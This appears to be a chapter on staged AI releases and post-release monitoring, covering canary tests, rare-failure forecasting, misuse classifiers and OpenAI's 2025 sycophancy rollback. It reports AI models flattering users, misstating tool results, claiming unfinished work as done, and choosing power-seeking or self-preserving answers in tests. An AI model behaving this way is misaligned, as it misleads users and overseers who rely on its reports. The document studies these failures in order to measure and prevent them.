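Software firms avoid much of this problem by picking the first users at random from everyone who will eventually get the new version. In a canary release, a firm sends a small share of its traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. It compares the two, then either increases the share or rolls back.

Even a small share of public traffic can provide a lot of evidence. At 1%, the invented model would run a million sessions a day, ten times as many as in the whole preview and spread over far more organisations. But real people run into the failures that provide this evidence. If the true rate of serious failures is 3 in 100,000 sessions, there would be about 30 a day.

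For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if these get worse. This approach suits a chatbot whose new prompt makes it format answers badly, but is less suitable for an agent that can delete records, because rolling back won't restore them.

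*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests limiting both an agent's traffic and its permissions during a canary. For agents that change records or trigger other processes, it suggests either a shadow mode, where the new version runs without its actions taking effect, or requiring a person to approve each action. It also recommends setting an explicit condition for stopping the canary and giving someone explicit authority to stop it. If the agent changes during the canary, the developer should usually treat the changed agent as a new candidate and start again. Otherwise, a clean record would combine results from different systems.

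Random assignment makes the comparison fair because both groups use the system during the same week. If a firm instead compared this week's new version with last week's old one, a holiday or a news story could account for the difference. The firm should assign whole users or organisations rather than single sessions, because a person who keeps switching between versions may carry habits from one to the other.

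Even a fair comparison can become less reliable over time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases are standard for software but have received little formal study for models whose incoming data are changing. A developer may have retrained the new version because the data had shifted, and the shift may have corrupted the retraining. The data may also keep shifting while the canary runs.

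Comparing two versions of a model takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut failures from 1% to 0.5%. For failures a hundred times rarer, the same formula gives about 370,000 prompts per version. A canary release is therefore good for catching common problems but not for showing that a rare one has improved.

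Firms can also mislead themselves by checking too often. Suppose two versions are equally good, and a firm raises an alarm whenever it sees a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If it checks seven times, each on fresh data, it has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Daily checks on the same growing set of data overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Tracking more measures adds to the problem, since 100 measures will produce about five false alarms at each check.

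The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a firm checks the results every day and widens access as soon as they look safe, each check is another chance for a risky version to pass by luck.

### How LinkedIn automated the decision to widen

LinkedIn's staff had been choosing the steps of each release themselves, and in 2015 they used more than 300 different sequences. Releases averaged four steps of about six days each. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) sets out a replacement named after speed, quality and risk.

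In their system, the early steps only limit damage. Staff move through some of the steps at 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users as quickly as the risk allows, then stay at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect. An even split gives the most precise comparison. At 5%, the margin of error is more than twice as wide. Waiting longer narrows it less than people expect, because after the first week the firm has already counted most visitors.

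Before each increase, the algorithm calculates a score by multiplying the relative change in a measure, the share of users affected and the share who would receive the release. A 4% drop that affects half of users, in a release to 10% of them, scores 0.2%. The algorithm compares the score with a limit staff have set. It uses minimum values for the two shares, so a very harmful change can't pass just because few people see it.

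LinkedIn checks the results daily, so it uses a sequential test, which is designed for repeated looks at growing data. Each day the test produces a score that works like a probability that the risk is within the limit. If the score is above about 83%, the algorithm widens access. If there is more than a 99% chance that the risk is too high, it rejects the expansion. Otherwise it waits for more data. After seven days without a decision, it assumes there is no effect and recommends widening access.

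Those settings allow up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, so that the chance of wrongly holding back a safe one is at most 1%. LinkedIn chose them because it could spot bad experiments quickly. That is reasonable for a new page layout, but the developer of a model that might help someone attack a hospital should want nearly the reverse error limits, and should wait by default when the evidence is unclear.

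Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the algorithm. After one day, it recommended widening 58% of them, and in every case it made the same recommendation with a week of data. It stopped 29% before they reached half of users. The rest reached that point in a median of 12 days, about half the original time. The replay shows that the algorithm is fast and consistent, but it doesn't test whether the changes it approved were harmless.

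LinkedIn's method judges each step against a fixed limit. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead gave the whole release a single budget for harm. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The firm sets a budget, which is the total loss it will accept over all stages, and a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. The loss is the difference between how users of the new version fared and how the same people would have fared with the old one.
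2. The firm divides the tolerance between the stages. A tolerance of 5% over ten stages allows about 0.5% for each.
3. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the average result under each version from the data so far, and how uncertain each estimate is. For the first stage, it relies on the firm's prior guess.
4. It finds the largest number of users who could get the new version while the chance of going over budget stays within that stage's tolerance. This means solving a quadratic equation. It never goes above half of the stage's users, and it chooses nobody if the risk is already too high.
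5. The firm assigns that many users at random, records the results and returns to step 3.

The paper's simulations show that a release can grow quickly. In several of them, each of ten stages has 500 users, the budget is 500 points, the tolerance is 5%, and the firm starts with almost no idea how good the new version is. Under the formula, 13 users get the new version in the first stage. If they do as well as everybody else, 206 users can get it in the second. If they average five points worse, about 55 still can, because the expected loss fits within the budget.

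In most of their tests, Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several patterns of results, and the algorithm went over budget in about 1.2% of them, within the 5% tolerance. It failed when the new version got steadily worse from one stage to the next, because it is built on the assumption that the next stage will resemble the earlier ones. They also tried it on a real six-stage LinkedIn release, using simulated individual results because the real ones were private. When the algorithm saved part of its budget for later stages, it produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen by hand.

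The failure is serious for AI because each stage of a release often admits a new kind of user, so results can get worse as access widens, even if the model hasn't changed. The algorithm also works from averages. A disaster that affects one user in 10,000 almost certainly won't appear among the first 13 users or the next 206, so both the average and the spread will look fine. The algorithm also assumes that one person's results don't depend on who else has the new version, which stops being true once a user posts a trick for getting round the safeguards.

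*Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) describes a related algorithm that also moves successful versions to larger groups. It is designed to keep the total loss during testing low, which doesn't help with rare disasters either.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

If a preview is too small, a developer could run far more trials in the laboratory. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on school mathematics problems with an evaluation size of one million. On one type of problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, a difference that ordinary tests would miss. Testing at this scale works well when a computer can check the answer, but deciding whether a long conversation did harm takes much longer.

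In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each request. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would probably look safe if tried once, but measuring the probability would show the risk.

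The forecast depends on how much more often the worst requests succeed as the sample grows. For example, a developer might measure 1,000 requests and find that the worst one in 100 succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and the worst one in 1,000 about once in 150. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −10 and −5, so a tenfold larger sample halves the logarithm. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests has a logarithm of −2.5 and succeeds about once in 12 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 succeeds more than once in four. The actual method takes logarithms twice, fits a straight line to the ten highest values, and extends it.

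The researchers tested this on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 requests for each. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same help.

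Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. However, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts missed badly. The errors were small in absolute terms because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Underestimating is the worse mistake because it can lead a developer to believe a risky model is safe.

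A more realistic test counted responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a telling keyword. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another test, they used 100,000 sets of instructions that developers might give a model, and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the test used invented multiple-choice questions, so the results may be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts.

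Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

For the 20 organisations, the developer could take a sample of requests, run each one many times and look for near misses. That would tell it much more than knowing only that nothing went wrong. Going from 100,000 sessions to one day of public use is a thousandfold increase, which is about as far as the researchers tested the method. A month would be another 30 times larger. The researchers expect the trend to continue at that scale but have not checked, because the test would need millions or billions of requests.

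The method assumes that later requests will come from the same mix as earlier ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small public test. They don't study attackers who change their approach after a refusal, or users who find new purposes for a model as it improves. A preview limited to vetted partners breaks the assumption from the start. Jones and colleagues also suggest running the forecast continuously during a release to include new kinds of request as they arrive. This seems to me the best use of the method, since a developer could pause the release when near misses became more frequent, without waiting for a real failure.

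The later paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies even rarer harmful outputs, which occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Plain sampling would take too long to measure these. One approach it tests splits the event into steps. If an output has to pass four steps, and one in ten gets through each, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000, but researchers need to measure only four chances of one in ten. The resulting estimate still describes a chosen mix of prompts, so it has the same problem when users behave differently.

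### Harms that a bigger sample won't reveal

Some harms take longer to appear than the stage lasts. If students gradually lose the ability to write without help, a two-week stage with ten million students still covers only two weeks of each student's use. LinkedIn sometimes measures slow effects by keeping about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month. Xu and colleagues recommend this when there is good reason to expect that people will change how they use a feature over time. The comparison works only while those users can't easily get the new version, or something very similar, elsewhere.

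Other harms fall on people who don't use the system. Someone who is tricked by a scam email may never have used the model that wrote it, so the loss won't appear in the scammer's session or feedback. Random assignment doesn't solve this. If users with the new version send more scams, the emails reach people in both groups and people in neither, so comparing the groups may show no difference.

Attackers can also wait for general release. Suppose that after release, one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 100 works. At 100 million sessions a day, there would be 100 successful attacks a day. If the 20 organisations contain no attackers, none of these attacks will show up in the preview, however many sessions it includes. An attacker who gets early access and finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret until general release.

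## Collecting evidence once people are using the system

During a release stage, a developer can learn only about what someone is measuring. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants to find out what organisations monitor after release and where they struggle. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers into six categories. The measures in the table's last column are examples.

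| Category | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of a coding agent's changes that pass the customer's own tests each week |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of chatbot replies that take more than ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and can people tell what the system is doing? | How often users approve an agent's action without opening the details |
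| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of accounts that get forbidden hacking help by rewording a refused request |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and rules? | Share of requests to delete personal data completed by the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | How much regular users of a homework chatbot still write without it |

The categories overlap. If an agent deletes the wrong customer record, that is a functionality failure. It is also a security failure if an attacker hid the instruction in an email, and a compliance failure if the law required the company to keep the record. Workshop participants focused more on human factors than the published papers did, and Rao and colleagues think this could be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

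Knowing what to measure doesn't tell a developer who has the data. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, divide the evidence into three kinds by where it comes from:

- **Model integration and usage:** which organisations build on a model, in which industries and countries, and for what products. The company hosting the model knows most about this.
- **Application usage:** what people do with the finished product, including flagged misuse and logs of agents' actions. The company running the product holds these records.
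- **Impacts and incidents:** harms, near misses and wider effects, such as lost jobs. Much of this evidence is with the people affected, who may never have used the product.

A developer that runs its own chatbot has plenty of the second kind, and most of the methods below depend on it.

### Waiting for people to report problems

User ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. Developers can also learn from users' behavior without asking them for feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses which model answers and keeps learning from signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer.

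Few users give ratings, and those who do aren't typical. One workshop participant told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Satisfied users can also misjudge an answer, for example by rating it highly when they haven't noticed an invented citation. Ratings misled OpenAI in this way in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured flattery directly in early tests on real traffic, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's finding that flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

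Ratings are therefore better for discovering problems than for counting them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations that could distort what Claude's users believe, value or do, used ratings for discovery. A language model first summarised relevant themes in conversations that users had rated. The researchers used these themes to develop classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, and then applied the classifiers to a sample of almost 1.5 million interactions from December 2025.

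Incident databases also rely on people reporting problems, but they can include harm to people who never used the system, such as victims of AI-written scams. The OECD, Partnership on AI and MIT each have one. The databases use different criteria, and workshop participants complained that they depend heavily on news coverage. A famous chatbot may therefore have more entries than an obscure one that fails more often. The entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has recorded how many uses went well.

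Harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never be reported. When harm is reported, someone still has to trace it to a particular output, which usually requires logs that only the company has. Companies have little reason to share these logs voluntarily. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, all AI incident reporting was voluntary, and they considered it less comprehensive than the compulsory schemes in other industries.

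### Classifiers and false alarms

Automated misuse classifiers can flag misuse that nobody has reported. A developer can run one on every message and use the result to block a reply, suspend an account or just count cases. This takes computing power for each message and staff time for each alarm. Classifiers miss kinds of misuse that nobody thought to define, and they often can't detect a user's intent. For example, a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same malware.

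Classifiers also produce many false alarms when what they look for is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In a million messages, 100 would show these signs. The classifier would catch 90 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one in 112 flagged messages would be correctly flagged. The GPT-2 detector in the earlier example had a much higher rate, one in six, mainly because machine-written posts made up 1% of the total.

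The number of alarms is also a bad estimate of how common the problem is. In this example the classifier flags about 1% of messages, a hundred times the true share. A developer that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, (1.0089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives the correct rate, 0.01%. But if the developer estimates the false alarm rate at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 0.12%, twelve times the true rate. If the developer estimates 1.1%, the result is negative. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its estimates significantly.

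A stricter classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Another option is to check the flagged messages again. If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms. In practice, their mistakes are often related. Both classifiers, and perhaps a tired human reviewer, might wrongly flag a chapter of a novel whose narrator thinks the television is talking to him.

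*Who's in Charge?* also worked in two steps, with a first screening that passed on 7.35% of interactions for closer classification. This saves a lot of computing, but the closer classification can't recover cases the screening missed.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to a wrongly flagged novelist does little harm, while closing the novelist's account could destroy months of work.

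### Reading conversations when there is no correct answer

Human reviewers understand context better than most classifiers and can notice problems that nobody has defined. But they are slow and expensive, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. Random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' time when a problem is rare. If the problem appears in 0.01% of messages, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random messages has a 90% chance of seeing no examples of it. Developers therefore often give reviewers conversations that a classifier has flagged or staff have chosen. Reviewers can judge how serious those cases are, but they can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

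OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found that the updated GPT-5 model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o. This is useful for comparing the two models on hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often either model responds badly in ordinary use.

The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of the responses they scored. If experts disagree this often, the developer has no agreed set of correct answers for checking a classifier, and a small improvement may only reflect which experts the developer asked.

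Agents can be even harder to judge. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that judging an auditing agent's work often takes professional judgement. An average accuracy of 87% might combine near-perfect results on routine bank reconciliations with frequent failures on the complicated cases where mistakes matter most.

Researchers tested their own monitoring method on an early auditing agent, using 220 runs on invented documents, some with planted errors. Their monitors couldn't tell which documents contained the errors, because faults in how the agent's parts were connected masked other differences. A monitor that checked the connections found the same fault in every run. Most of the researchers work for one company, Reins AI, and they report no data from real customers, so the result may not hold for more mature agents. It still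 suggests looking first for failures that can be clearly confirmed or ruled out, such as an agent reporting that it ran a test when its log contains no such test.

### Summaries that hide individual conversations

Developers can also use AI models to summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's early system for this, which the company built to learn how people use AI assistants. Anthropic also used it to find coordinated abuse and to watch for unexpected problems around launches. Clio works in five steps:

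1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model reads a sample from each group, along with contrasting examples from other groups, and writes a summary.
4. The system removes groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
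5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse.

Anthropic has since let outsiders use this kind of analysis. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio to sort 249,834 Claude conversations into 891 groups, covering matters such as how critical the task was and how much users engaged with Claude's answers.

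Before sharing that data, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. These made up less than 5% of the total, or up to about 13,000 conversations. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how people work with Claude but almost none about misuse.

The privacy protections also hide rare problems. Suppose the system removes groups of fewer than 50 conversations. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so the system would remove it from the results. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, but the problem would show up only if the software put at least half of them in the same group. Summaries are good at revealing common uses that nobody expected, but classifiers are better at finding rare dangers that are already known.

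Other companies make similar compromises. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters first removed personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers then analysed only the output of classifiers and simple measurements, and published only figures that combined data from more than 200 users. Stronger privacy protection usually means less detail, and even several layers of protection can fail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a way to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

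Anthropic has also used Clio during a limited stage. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used it on the model's external access programme to study the emotions expressed in the model's replies. This was part of an assessment of the model's welfare, not of misuse by partners.

### Measuring failures in real traffic

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour by having it write new replies to old ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on earlier models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they sampled about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after the launch. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the final reply in each conversation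 for 20 kinds of failure. The table gives rates for five of these per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting something as true that its written reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
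| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using web search as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But it also predicted that encouragement of emotional dependence would fall slightly, and the rate more than doubled. Over all 20 failures, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They did better on large changes. Across three releases, when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

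Re-running old conversations is therefore useful for spotting problems before launch, but it doesn't replace measurement afterwards. It also takes a lot of computing, because one model has to write every new reply and another has to grade it.

The usual alternative is a fixed test made from conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. They can also move in the opposite direction from error rates in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the test for help with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. For large changes in the failures that both methods covered, fixed tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for re-running ordinary conversations.

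Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, a baseline drawn from several weeks of measurements is much safer than one drawn only from the last week before a release.

The second row of the table counts only statements that contradict the model's own written reasoning, so it leaves out honest mistakes, which are far more common. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from the original GPT-5 thinking model (4,800 per 100,000) and 22.0% from the older o3 (22,000 per 100,000). The models and conversations differ from those in the table, but most of the gap between these rates and the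 table's probably comes from differences in what they count.

OpenAI's mental health figures from October 2025 need the same care. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. That would make about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one.

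These figures describe users' distress, which may be unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages (30 per 100,000) indicated heightened attachment in users. The GPT-5.4 figure of 32.1 per 100,000 is similar, but it counts replies that encourage dependence.

OpenAI said in the same post that an update to GPT-5 had cut poor responses about emotional reliance by roughly 80% in real traffic. It didn't give the rate before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how many poor responses remained. The definitions may have changed since then, but the later rise between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is a good reason to keep measuring a problem after fixing it.

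All these rates also depend on the grader. An AI grader that checks only the final reply will miss a harm that builds up over fifty replies, each of which seems fine by itself.

Re-running is harder with agents because their actions affect things outside the conversation. A new model with access to live systems during the test might cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When this model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a checking model could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones.

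Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its private traffic, but they can try the method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents, which is unsurprising because WildChat contains mostly short chats from before agents were common.

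### Conversations the developer never sees

The GPT-5.4 measurements left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. There are good privacy reasons for most of these exclusions. But the first users in trusted-access programmes tend to use the API or a coding agent, so the measurements cover almost none of the kinds of use that come first in many staged releases.

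Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. The developer can still run a classifier on each message as it arrives, but it can't reexamine the messages later. If it discovers a new kind of failure in June, it can't check those customers' conversations from May for the same problem.

Deployers and developers each have information the other lacks. Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on another company's model. The developer may see the model's inputs and outputs but not which refused claims customers later won on appeal. The insurer sees the appeals but doesn't know that three other insurers had the same problem after last week's model update, so each company could treat the evidence it has as a minor local problem.

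Sharing whole conversations would help, but Rao and colleagues cite research warning that logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Deployers could usually share simple counts instead, such as how many sessions they ran on each version of the model and how often their staff overruled it. If three insurers reported a jump in overruled decisions on the same day, the developer would know where to look. Developers and deployers can agree on this most easily before a stage begins, when the developer can still make sharing a condition of access.

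Even the deployer's records can be incomplete. Workshop participants worried about employees who use AI through personal accounts and devices. A hospital that carefully monitors its approved assistant may have no record of a nurse pasting notes into another assistant on her phone.

Developers get the least evidence about how a model is used when they release its weights openly. A cloud company that hosts the model for its customers may have usage records, but when people run the model on their own machines, the developer gets no usage records, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. The developer can count downloads, but a single download might serve a million people through somebody else's product or never be run.

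## Correcting a released system, and when user feedback misleads

When monitoring reveals a possible fault, the developer still has to reproduce it, find the cause, choose a remedy and check that it worked. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows these steps for a mostly harmless fault in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the search. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase didn't cause much alarm until GPT-5.4 used the word even more often.

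OpenAI then checked which conversations the goblin mentions came from. "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's answers and the model learns to write more like the high-scoring ones. The score, or reward, for sounding nerdy was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. As these words became more common in nerdy answers, they increased at nearly the same rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples of these words in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5.

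In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so goblins reappeared in its output, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

### What each remedy can break

OpenAI used several remedies for the goblins because the remedies work at different speeds. The times below are rough and assume that the developer hosts the model.

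| Remedy | Time to take effect | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation) | Hours | Quality on tasks unrelated to the fault |
| Add a filter | Hours if a suitable classifier exists, otherwise weeks | Honest requests that resemble the fault |
| Restrict or remove a feature | Hours to days | Useful work that depended on the feature |
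| Roll back | About a day | Improvements made since the earlier version, whose own faults return |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | Almost any behaviour |

A developer can limit the harm with a fast remedy while it works on a slower one. It then needs to repeat its earlier tests, because fixing one fault may cause another.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, meant to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that answers became about 12% shorter, but factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. Scores fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100 on a set of hard health questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental health test. Testing only for flattery would have missed the higher error rates and lower scores.

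### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known correction also concerned flattery. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

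In training, OpenAI rewards a model's answers for several qualities, such as being correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

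A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward makes up 60% of the total and the thumbs reward 40%, the flattering answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.68.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

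Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), four employees said that these users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return each day.

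Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh their unease against good quantitative results, and it decided to launch. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers this decision the company's biggest mistake.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Citing three employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post suggests.

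The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. It was also staged. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version before paying subscribers did.

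But the earlier version was sycophantic too. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say these included the March version that OpenAI restored. Going back further would have undone gains in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users said it was colder and felt they had lost a friend.

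### Why a bigger A/B test would not have helped

A larger test reduces random error, but it can't correct a measure that favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers they rate from an old version and 83% from a new one, because the new one flatters them while giving worse advice. With 1,000 rated answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, so the firm can't be sure that users prefer either. With 100,000 from each, the margin is about 0.3 points, so the firm would be confident that users prefer the new version and could choose it despite its worse advice.

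OpenAI's A/B test also wasn't an independent check on the training. The company had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and those ratings were among the measures it used in A/B tests. A good score could mean that the model had become more helpful or better at pleasing people.

A longer test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But people who become dependent on a flattering chatbot may also report satisfaction and keep using it.

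OpenAI needed a test that did not depend on users' approval. For example, a tester can give a model the same essay several times, sometimes claiming to have written it and sometimes claiming to dislike it, and check whether the model's assessment changes. Researchers had already published such tests, and OpenAI could have run one without exposing any users to the new version.

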